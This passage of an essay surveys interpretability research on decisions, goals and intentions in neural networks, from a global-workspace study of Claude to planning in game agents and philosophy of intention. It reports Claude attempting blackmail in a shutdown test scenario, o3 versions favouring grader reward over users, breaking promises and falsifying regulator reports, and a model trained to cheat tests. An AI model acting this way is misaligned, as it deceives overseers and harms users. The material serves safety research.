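| Yes | No | Yes | The choice depends on the site, but perhaps not on the signal that the probe reads |
| Yes | No | No | The signal may be only a copy of a choice made elsewhere |
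| No | Yes | Yes | The site probably matters, in a form that the probe misses |
| No | Yes | No | The push may use a route that the model does not normally use |
| No | No | Yes | The site may support the task in general, or removing it may disrupt another site |
| No | No | No | There is no evidence that the site plays a part |

A "no" in the table is usually weaker evidence than a "yes", because a better probe, a better steering direction or a larger removal might turn it into a "yes". For example, experiments by Katz and colleagues gave LIP a "no" for removal, but later experiments by Jeurissen and colleagues gave it a "yes" for the first few hundred trials.

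In language models, researchers can test more directly whether a prompt normally influences a choice through a particular site. They change the prompt so that the model would choose differently, but hold the site at the value it had under the original prompt. If the model keeps its original choice, the prompt's influence must pass mainly through that site. If the choice changes anyway, other routes are enough to change it. This test is less likely than ablation to push the network into an unusual state, because the model itself produced the site's value. But later layers may still receive conflicting information from the site and the new prompt.

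## Does a model have a shared workspace where its decisions come together?

The experiments so far mostly looked for a choice at one site, such as a layer, a token position or a brain area. A choice might instead depend on a shared system in which one part can leave a result for any other part to use. A leading theory of consciousness holds that the human brain has such a system, and in July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of something similar in the company's Claude models.

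### A workspace without an audience

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in a 1988 book. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache summarise the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In this version, the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks like seeing, understanding speech and keeping one's balance, which work in parallel and largely independently. A few of their results enter a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts them to all the other processors. A person can then talk about this information, reason with it and use it to control what they do next. Dehaene and Naccache think the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres, which are most common in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex.

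They also think information enters the workspace abruptly. When a stimulus is just strong enough for a person to notice, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. They call this ignition. The response to a weaker stimulus soon dies out. At the threshold, the same stimulus produces a full response on some trials and only a weak one on others.

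The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the idea of an inner decision-maker who looks over the evidence in one place, a picture that the word "workspace" can suggest. He called it the Cartesian theatre, after René Descartes. If such a decision-maker existed, we would still have to explain how it understands what it sees and decides what to do. Dennett also argued that the brain has no single point that information must reach to become conscious, because different regions settle different things at different times.

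Workspace theory can avoid this objection if nothing has to watch the workspace. Information there matters only because many processors respond to it, much as people are famous because many others know of them, not because they have entered a particular building. Dennett himself wrote of "fame in the brain", which Dehaene and Naccache equate with broadcasting.

Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, noted that several people had found no sign of a shared workspace in standard language models. He added that a system with enough capacity might not need one, because it could make large amounts of information available to many of its parts.

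### The Jacobian lens

Researchers usually test whether information has reached a person's workspace by checking whether the person can report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for internal states that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They then tested whether these states had the other properties of a workspace.

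They found the states with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how much a slight change in each input to a system changes each output.

1. Run the model on a text. For one layer and token position, calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream would change the final layer's vector at that position and at every later one.

2. Average these effects over token positions and over about a thousand texts. This produces one matrix for each layer:

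J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

Here h_layer is the residual stream at the chosen layer, h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, and E stands for the average.

3. To read a state, multiply it by J, then convert the result into token scores as the logit lens does.

The averaging separates what a state stands for from its use in one text. Suppose a push in some direction raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in every text, and raises the score of "Paris" by 0.9 but only in the one-third of texts that ask about a capital. The averages are 0.5 for "France" and 0.3 for "Paris", so the lens labels the direction "France". With only a single text about capitals, the lens would have labelled it "Paris".

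The logit lens skips the multiplication by J, in effect assuming that every layer encodes information the same way as the last one. The two lenses agree in the last few layers, but the J-lens can read intermediate results at earlier layers where the logit lens gives mostly noise. The J-lens is worse than both the logit lens and the tuned lens at predicting the model's next token. That is not a problem here, because it is meant to find what the model is working with, which may differ from what the model is about to write.

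The lens assigns each token its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean all the states that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a state accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. To swap one concept for another, the researchers exchange the amounts of the two concepts' directions in the state and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

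### Five properties

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. To study self-report, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and when they swapped this for "rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This result is to be expected, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. For a better test, the researchers used concept vectors they had obtained without the lens. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

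The second property is deliberate control. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle layers, the lens showed "orange", a word in neither the instruction nor the sentence. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

The evidence for control is weaker than these examples suggest. Mentioning a concept in the prompt, or telling Claude not to think about it, brought the concept into the J-space almost as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it. However, the concept appeared much less often when the instruction described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it. So instructions can make a concept appear less often in the J-space, but some of the apparent concentration is a reaction to the word itself.

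The experiments on reasoning used questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the middle step to find the answer, and that the swaps don't work merely because the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8".

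In a further 90 questions, the researchers again split each concept's vector in two. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant part of the J-space at its original values, the answer changed in 6% of cases. This resembles the test described earlier, which holds a site fixed while changing everything else. The result suggests that most of the influence in these questions passes through the J-space.

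If the J-space broadcasts its contents, the same swap should also work for many different purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Most failures involved concepts that had been weak in the lens before the swap. The evidence for broadcasting is good for countries but much weaker for some other subjects.

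The last property is selectivity: routine processing should not need the workspace. Claude read a Spanish passage that never named the language. After its internal representation of Spanish was swapped for French, Claude said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" during both kinds of task, but continuing the passage did not depend on that representation.

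### What Claude can do without it

To suppress the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position across a band of layers, except those for words that Claude was likely to write next. Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text, finding an answer in a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. But its accuracy on the questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero when the researchers used the widest band of layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets also became much worse, scoring well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

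Claude did better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately, probably because the J-space does not have to hold results that are already in the text.

### From the first layers to the last

The J-space works differently at different depths. With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the lens gives mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, it shows abstract concepts that often persist over many tokens. In the last layers, it shows the token that Claude is about to write. For example, while Claude was copying the word "crookedly" and concentrating on citrus fruits, the reading changed from "orange" in the middle layers to "edly" at the end. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

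The lack of readable content in the early layers could be a fault of the lens, so the researchers also ran a test that did not use it. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the model's state changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, the state stayed close to the one for the first country until the blend reached some proportion, then switched sharply to the one for the second. When the blend was most evenly balanced, the state was close to the first country's in some sentences and the second's in others, and rarely in between.

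This looks like ignition and is good evidence that the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous word at around this depth. But interpreting a word is different from deciding what to do. The rest of the model's state also became all-or-none, somewhat later and less sharply, so the change is not limited to the J-space.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to measure ignition in models from five families. In the theory, the chance of ignition depends on the strength of the stimulus, s:

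P(ignition) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − s₀)))

Here s₀ is the threshold and β is the steepness. If s₀ is 0.5 and s rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability rises from 0.38 to 0.62 when β is 5, but from 0.01 to 0.99 when β is 50. Rahbar fitted a curve of this shape to the accuracy of probes across layers. This measures how suddenly information becomes readable from one layer to the next, not how the network responds to stronger or weaker input. Rahbar expected stronger input to make the curve steeper, but the results did not confirm this.

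### How much like the brain's workspace?

The theory describes separate processors that compete for entry to a workspace and receive its broadcasts through loops of connections. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors in Claude, and a forward pass has no loops. The model's many layers and the tokens it reads back can partly substitute for loops, but each token carries far less information than the state that produced it. But attention lets the model retrieve internal states from much earlier in the text, so it has less need than a brain to keep information active.

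The J-space consists of directions in the same activity that carries everything else, so it also has no neurons of its own. Dehaene and Naccache, by contrast, expect the brain to have specialised workspace neurons. They call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research but consider the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference. In their first draft, they also objected that the paper had not shown ignition. The test with blended countries was a response to such comments, but they still say ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

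They also thought that 25 concepts at once was a lot, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Later tests lowered the estimate. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of them at a time across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

The lens can identify only concepts whose name is a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". It also does not show how concepts relate to each other, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could fit several different thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, which is perhaps the most important gap for anyone looking for a decision point.

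In the same set of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that Claude has some representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has. The lens selects directions that strongly influence later output, so we should expect them to have wide effects even if they have little else in common.

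There is some evidence of a shared mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that seemed to specialise in copying J-space content between token positions. When the researchers planted a concept in Claude's activity, Claude could report it 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time with these heads removed. Removing random heads did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads were chosen by their average scores and may each handle only part of the J-space.

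Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, repeated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an unstated middle step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so the result does not show that Qwen used the middle step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no position on whether it is a global workspace.

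### A decision site or a medium?

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last result had made it happy or sad. They then asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and to answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these contents between the two versions, Claude's choice reversed in both cases.

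The J-space therefore held something that could determine the choice before Claude wrote the letter. But other parts of the network had to work out from the prompt that "switch" was the right strategy and put it in the J-space. If the model made its decision in those other parts, the J-space only passed on the result.

He and Wu (2026) devised a test for this kind of problem in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* They built a small language model with separate modules that could communicate only through a workspace. One module had information about who was holding each object, and another had information about where each person was. In one version of the test, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores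 the message, the model answers "room". If the message contains a finished answer that the second module passes on, the model answers "kitchen". If the second module combines "Bill" with its own information about where Bill is, the model answers "hospital".

The model answered "hospital" in 97% of cases, so the second module was using the message to work out the answer. In other experiments, He and Wu compared two models that differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers and the other combined the message with its own knowledge, but cutting the channel had the same effect on both. Ablation can therefore show that a choice depends on a workspace, but not what the workspace contributes.

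The country swaps in Claude provide similar evidence. The same change from "France" to "China" produced a capital, a language or a continent, depending on the question, so the J-space can't have held just one finished answer. Later parts of the network must have combined the country with the question. The experiment with A and B is harder to interpret because the history ended in A both times. The strategy the researchers moved might have meant "switch" or included a preference for B. They could test this by moving it into a happy prompt whose history ended in B. Claude would then answer A only if it combined "switch" with its last choice.

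The contents of the J-space can also influence choices with more at stake. In one test scenario, Claude discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Recognising the scenario as artificial thus seems to have prevented some attempts, although Claude still didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of the runs with those directions removed. Nanda points out that removing them also makes the model less likely to write the words in its reasoning, which could have changed the outcome by itself.

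Other choices seem to bypass the J-space. Claude can break a line of text at the right width without any sign of the character count in the lens. When a question required the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. But a similar swap during ordinary writing did not move the line break. Claude also chose well among multiple-choice answers with much of the J-space suppressed. That result is less clear, because the researchers deliberately left the directions for likely next tokens intact, and these would usually include the letter of the answer.

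Even when a choice depends on the J-space, it may depend on different layers for different reasons. In one experiment, an early representation of "France" helped Claude hold the word back, while a later one helped produce it. Claude was given a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which suggested France without naming it, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" between layers 75 and 92 made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country.

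The middle band therefore looks more like a medium that some decisions pass through than a place where the model makes them. It covers more than half of the layers, and the model has a separate set of these states at every token position. Nothing in these experiments suggests that any component reads all the contents and picks an action, as the audience in Dennett's theatre would. The effect of a concept in the J-space on a choice depends on which later components use it and what they use it for.

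## How do models that act represent their goals?

When researchers swapped concepts in Claude's J-space, they looked for the effect on a single answer. An agent that plays a game or works through a coding task takes many steps towards one outcome, so we can also ask what keeps those steps directed at it. "Goal" can mean what a prompt states, such as reaching the exit of a maze, or what an observer infers from the agent's behaviour. It can also mean a goal representation inside the network, which steers behaviour towards an outcome. This representation may match neither the stated goal nor the inferred one.

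Competent behaviour does not show which goal a network has learned. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" required much the same moves, and a perfect record would have fitted either goal. The two goals required clearly different moves only when the cheese was elsewhere. In some of these mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others it headed for the corner.

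### Goals and plans in small networks

About halfway through the maze network, its activity forms 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues saw high activity at the cheese's location in 11 of them. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, then checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers across all the channels, often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze.

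These channels influence where the network goes, but other parts of the network must also track the cheese, because moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels. The network sometimes failed to go to the edited location, just as it sometimes failed to go to real cheese, so the channels seem to represent where the cheese is, while something else determines whether the network goes there.

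Researchers have also found plans in game-playing networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network that proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activity at the squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, though this varied greatly with the position.

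Even a plan that influences the output may not determine it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and interfering with it made the right move less likely. But the late layers favoured safer moves, and the network usually replaced a sacrifice or an attack with a quiet move. When the researchers steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

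The most complete evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time to compute before its first move. The researchers also edited the network's activity to favour the long route in levels where a box could take a short or a long one. The network then took the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

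Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network builds its routes. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts them back when they run into obstacles. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker, as in the winner-take-all circuit described earlier. The researchers then erased what the network's 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, which lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Researchers can therefore read and steer the plans in these networks, and removing the plans makes the networks solve fewer puzzles.

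A plan is different from a goal. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a failed search for an internal measure of how good each plan is. The network may have no separate record of its goal. Its connections extend paths backwards from the targets, and aiming at the targets may consist only of this process.

### A language model in a maze

A language model can receive its goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B move through mazes drawn in text, one step at a time. They prompted it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible, and used a search algorithm to find the best moves. The model's moves were among the best 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes (7 by 7 squares) and 78.7% of the time in the largest (15 by 15). This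 share also fell as the researchers added walls, from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference.

We would expect these results from an agent that pursues the stated goal with limited skill. But the model also responded to things irrelevant to the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached G every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only these moves might infer that getting the key was one of the model's goals.

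An agent that performs poorly may still be pursuing the goal, but with a mistaken picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes on the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probes classified each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A probe with one hidden layer was right for about 70% of squares. In mazes where it scored 75.7%, a linear probe scored only 39.1%. The model therefore seems to encode the maze in a form that takes some computation to extract, though the stronger probe may be computing part of the layout itself.

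The resulting map was coarse. It usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares too, and it showed the walls poorly. Even in the largest mazes, the probe's top prediction for each position was on average less than two steps from the true one.

Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches probably happened by chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged over maze sizes), so the model must have used information about the maze that the probe missed.

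As the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded from its activity fell from 75% to 60%, but its next move became easier to decode. A decoder trained to predict up to ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from after it. The earlier activity was better for predicting the first five moves together, but the decoder got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that had only the rough direction of the goal could beat that by repeating one move five times. The evidence that the model encodes its next move is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it encodes a longer plan.

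As with rhymes, a model might not use a plan that a decoder can read. Arghal and colleagues did not alter the decoded plans to see whether the model's moves would change to match. They did test the model's information about the maze. They moved the agent or the goal so that a different move was best, then patched in the resulting activity. In 456 attempts, patching any one of three layers never changed the move. Patching all layers at once did, but only at the tokens that spelled out the maze, which is close to changing the prompt, or at the token just before the answer, which is close to changing the output.

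These failures mean that nobody has found a counterpart in this model to the channels that track the cheese. The model may still use its map, because a patch at one layer doesn't change the information that other token positions have already copied from lower layers.

### When actions and beliefs disagree

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked whether the same model's moves fit what it seems to believe. They used a single 9-by-9 maze with a key and a door. Probes estimated the probability, q(s), that the model assigned to each possible state s of the game, meaning where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also estimated how much the model valued each state, by finding the values that made its actual moves most probable. This technique is called inverse reinforcement learning. The expected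 value of a move a is then

V(a) = sum over s of q(s) × (value of the state that a leads to from s)

and the belief-action gap is

gap = V(best move) − V(move taken)

Suppose the probes give a 0.6 probability that the agent is at square X and a 0.4 probability that it is at Y. Moving right is worth 2 from X and 0 from Y, while moving up is worth 1 from either. Moving right then has an expected value of 1.2 and moving up has 1.0, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.2.

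Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its beliefs, as estimated by probes, was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs, even though the probes' estimates of those beliefs became less precise. In game states not used to train the probes, their estimates of the agent's square were exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

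However, a less precise estimate can shrink the gap by itself. If the probes in the example had been certain that the agent was at X, moving up would have produced a gap of 1.0 instead of 0.2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less precise probes rather than better choices. The estimated values were also unreliable. On held-out data, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how far the model departs from its beliefs.

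Three cases provide more direct evidence. In each, the model chose to move in a direction but, when asked, correctly reported that a wall blocked that direction. These cases show that an action can conflict with a reported belief, but not how often this happens.

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's preference developed in 1,276 decisions. They cut off the reasoning at 98,310 points in total and measured the probabilities of the four moves at each. This method resembles the forced answers that Datta and colleagues collected. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and in the median decision it settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. Among 753 decisions in which the model also announced a choice in the text, the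 preference almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

Okcu and colleagues call this point commitment, but they identify it in hindsight, as the point after which the preferred move did not change again. Adding a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct still switched the preferred move in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence switched it in only 9.6% of cases. So the model was often not committed, in the sense used for the rats, even when it strongly preferred one move.

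The researchers asked the model six questions about the current state of the maze at each point. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and the correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of those cases. So, as far as these questions could detect, most changes of move did not come from correcting a mistake about the maze.

Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect than changing its text. Steering the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction did. Replacing all the activity at those tokens in one layer produced it in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues chose this site because a probe could detect how decided the model was there, but the model may encode which move it prefers somewhere else. Later layers could also still access the earlier reasoning through attention.

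### An aim that no prompt states

Training may also give a model aims that no prompt mentions. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model could learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As with the cheese and the corner, the two aims produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what users want.

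Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and at greater length in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a test that changes a model's beliefs about the grader:

1. Use a language model to write thousands of false documents, such as articles and memos, which state that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. Make a second set with the preferences reversed.

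2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party prefers, and never show a model acting on it, so the copies can't simply imitate an example.

3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use double quotation marks.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of double marks when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

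A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The documents have to put the grader and the users in conflict, because a model trying to please users might otherwise assume that they want whatever the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to every party in the documents.

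The researchers also created a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
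|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 40% | 24% |
| Latest | 87% | 9% |

The latest version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

The evidence that this tendency grows with training comes from a single run, and the growth was small or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. The method also made some mistakes when the researchers checked it on models they had trained to please a known party. For example, it showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. But the method detected a large change in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, that model's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for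 the original model.

Documents about the grader's taste in code affected coding style, and separate documents about honesty affected promises and reports to regulators. These choices have little in common, so a general tendency to do what the grader rewards explains the results better than a separate habit for each task. This is good evidence about which aim to attribute to the later versions of o3, but it does not identify a goal representation, because the researchers retrained the whole network on the documents and measured only its behaviour. One internal variable that stands for the grader's wishes could produce these results, but so could many parts of the network that each respond separately to the new information. The test also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it as a means to something else. It is a separate question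 what would make either aim an intention.

Work on other models hints at where such an aim might be. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic found representations of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that steering against them changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Researchers could look for a similar representation in o3 by patching activity between the two copies of the latest version, from the one that had learned that the grader rewards honesty into the other. If a small, specific patch made the second copy keep its promises across different tasks, that would be much better evidence of a goal representation than the difference in behaviour alone.

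## Can a system whose activity is distributed have intentions at all?

The later versions of o3 seem to have aimed at whatever the grader rewarded, but aiming at something may require less than intending it. To find out whether a network can have intentions, we need to know what an intention does and whether a state spread across thousands of units could do it.

### What an intention does

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, begins with plans for the future. His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He could wait until Sunday and decide then, but people have limited time to think, and they need to coordinate with others, such as the spouse who will meet him when he lands. On his account, an intention helps in several ways:

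- It settles a question. He stops asking whether to fly on Sunday.
- It raises problems about means. He now has to work out how to get to the airport.
- It screens out incompatible options. An afternoon limousine would clash with his plan to meet an old friend, so he only compares a cab with a bus.
- It controls conduct. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one.
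- It resists reconsideration. He normally doesn't reopen the question unless something relevant changes, and sometimes not even then.

This resistance can make it reasonable to do something you would have decided against on reflection. Suppose you are on your way to a play and learn that you could go to a string quartet concert instead. If you stopped to think, you would choose the concert, because you would enjoy it 3 units more. But thinking it over and rearranging the evening would reduce your enjoyment by 5 units, so it makes sense to carry on to the play. People rarely do this calculation, and Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habits of reconsidering in some situations and not in others. An intention is still easier to undo than the commitment that Luo and colleagues found in rats, because you would have to reconsider if you learned that the theatre was closed.

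*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned this account into a formal logic for artificial agents. It defines an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved, impossible, or no longer important. The agent checks whether its actions worked and tries again if they didn't. In this logic, an agent need not intend the side effects it foresees. For example, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled may expect pain without intending it, so she won't try to bring it about if the filling turns out to be painless.

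*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) uses an example to separate intentions from desires. A writer may want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both. It is not irrational to have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend both. We can extend the example to predictions. Suppose the writer knows from experience that he will probably end up playing. He now wants and expects to play, but if he is still deciding, he doesn't yet intend to. If he then hears that the court is closed, he can correct his prediction and do nothing more, whereas if he had intended to play, he would have had a reason to look for another court.

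*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, rather than a separate kind of state. On that view, a network that can have desires and beliefs needs nothing further to have intentions.

Elizabeth Anscombe started from actions instead of plans. In her 1957 book *Intention*, she held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. If someone asks why you are ringing a doorbell, you might give a reason, such as "to see whether anyone is home", or reject the question by saying "I didn't realise I was leaning on it".

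The two approaches can give different answers. Bratman describes a player who aims at two video-game targets, one with each hand, and gets a reward for hitting either. The player knows that he can't hit both, because the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. He hits the first target in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. But he was trying equally hard to hit the second, so if he intended to hit the first, he must have intended to hit both, which is inconsistent with what he knows. Bratman concludes that the player hit the first target intentionally without intending to hit it. Evidence that a system acts for reasons is therefore not enough to show that it has the planning states Bratman describes.

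### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that a certain kind of neural network leaves no room for states like these. Folk psychology is our everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. The argument is about beliefs, but Ramsey and colleagues think it extends to the other attitudes too. It has four steps:

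1. Folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate states, each with its own content and each able to cause behaviour without the others.
2. In some networks, no part or state stands for one belief in particular.
3. If such networks turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory, then people have nothing that matches folk psychology's description of beliefs.
4. When a better theory contains nothing like the things an older theory described, we should conclude that those things do not exist.

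To support the claim about folk psychology, they describe Alice, who goes to her office wanting both to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant. Folk psychology allows that only her wish to talk to the assistant made her go this time, even though she might have gone just to send the emails. It also assumes there is a fact about which desire made her go.

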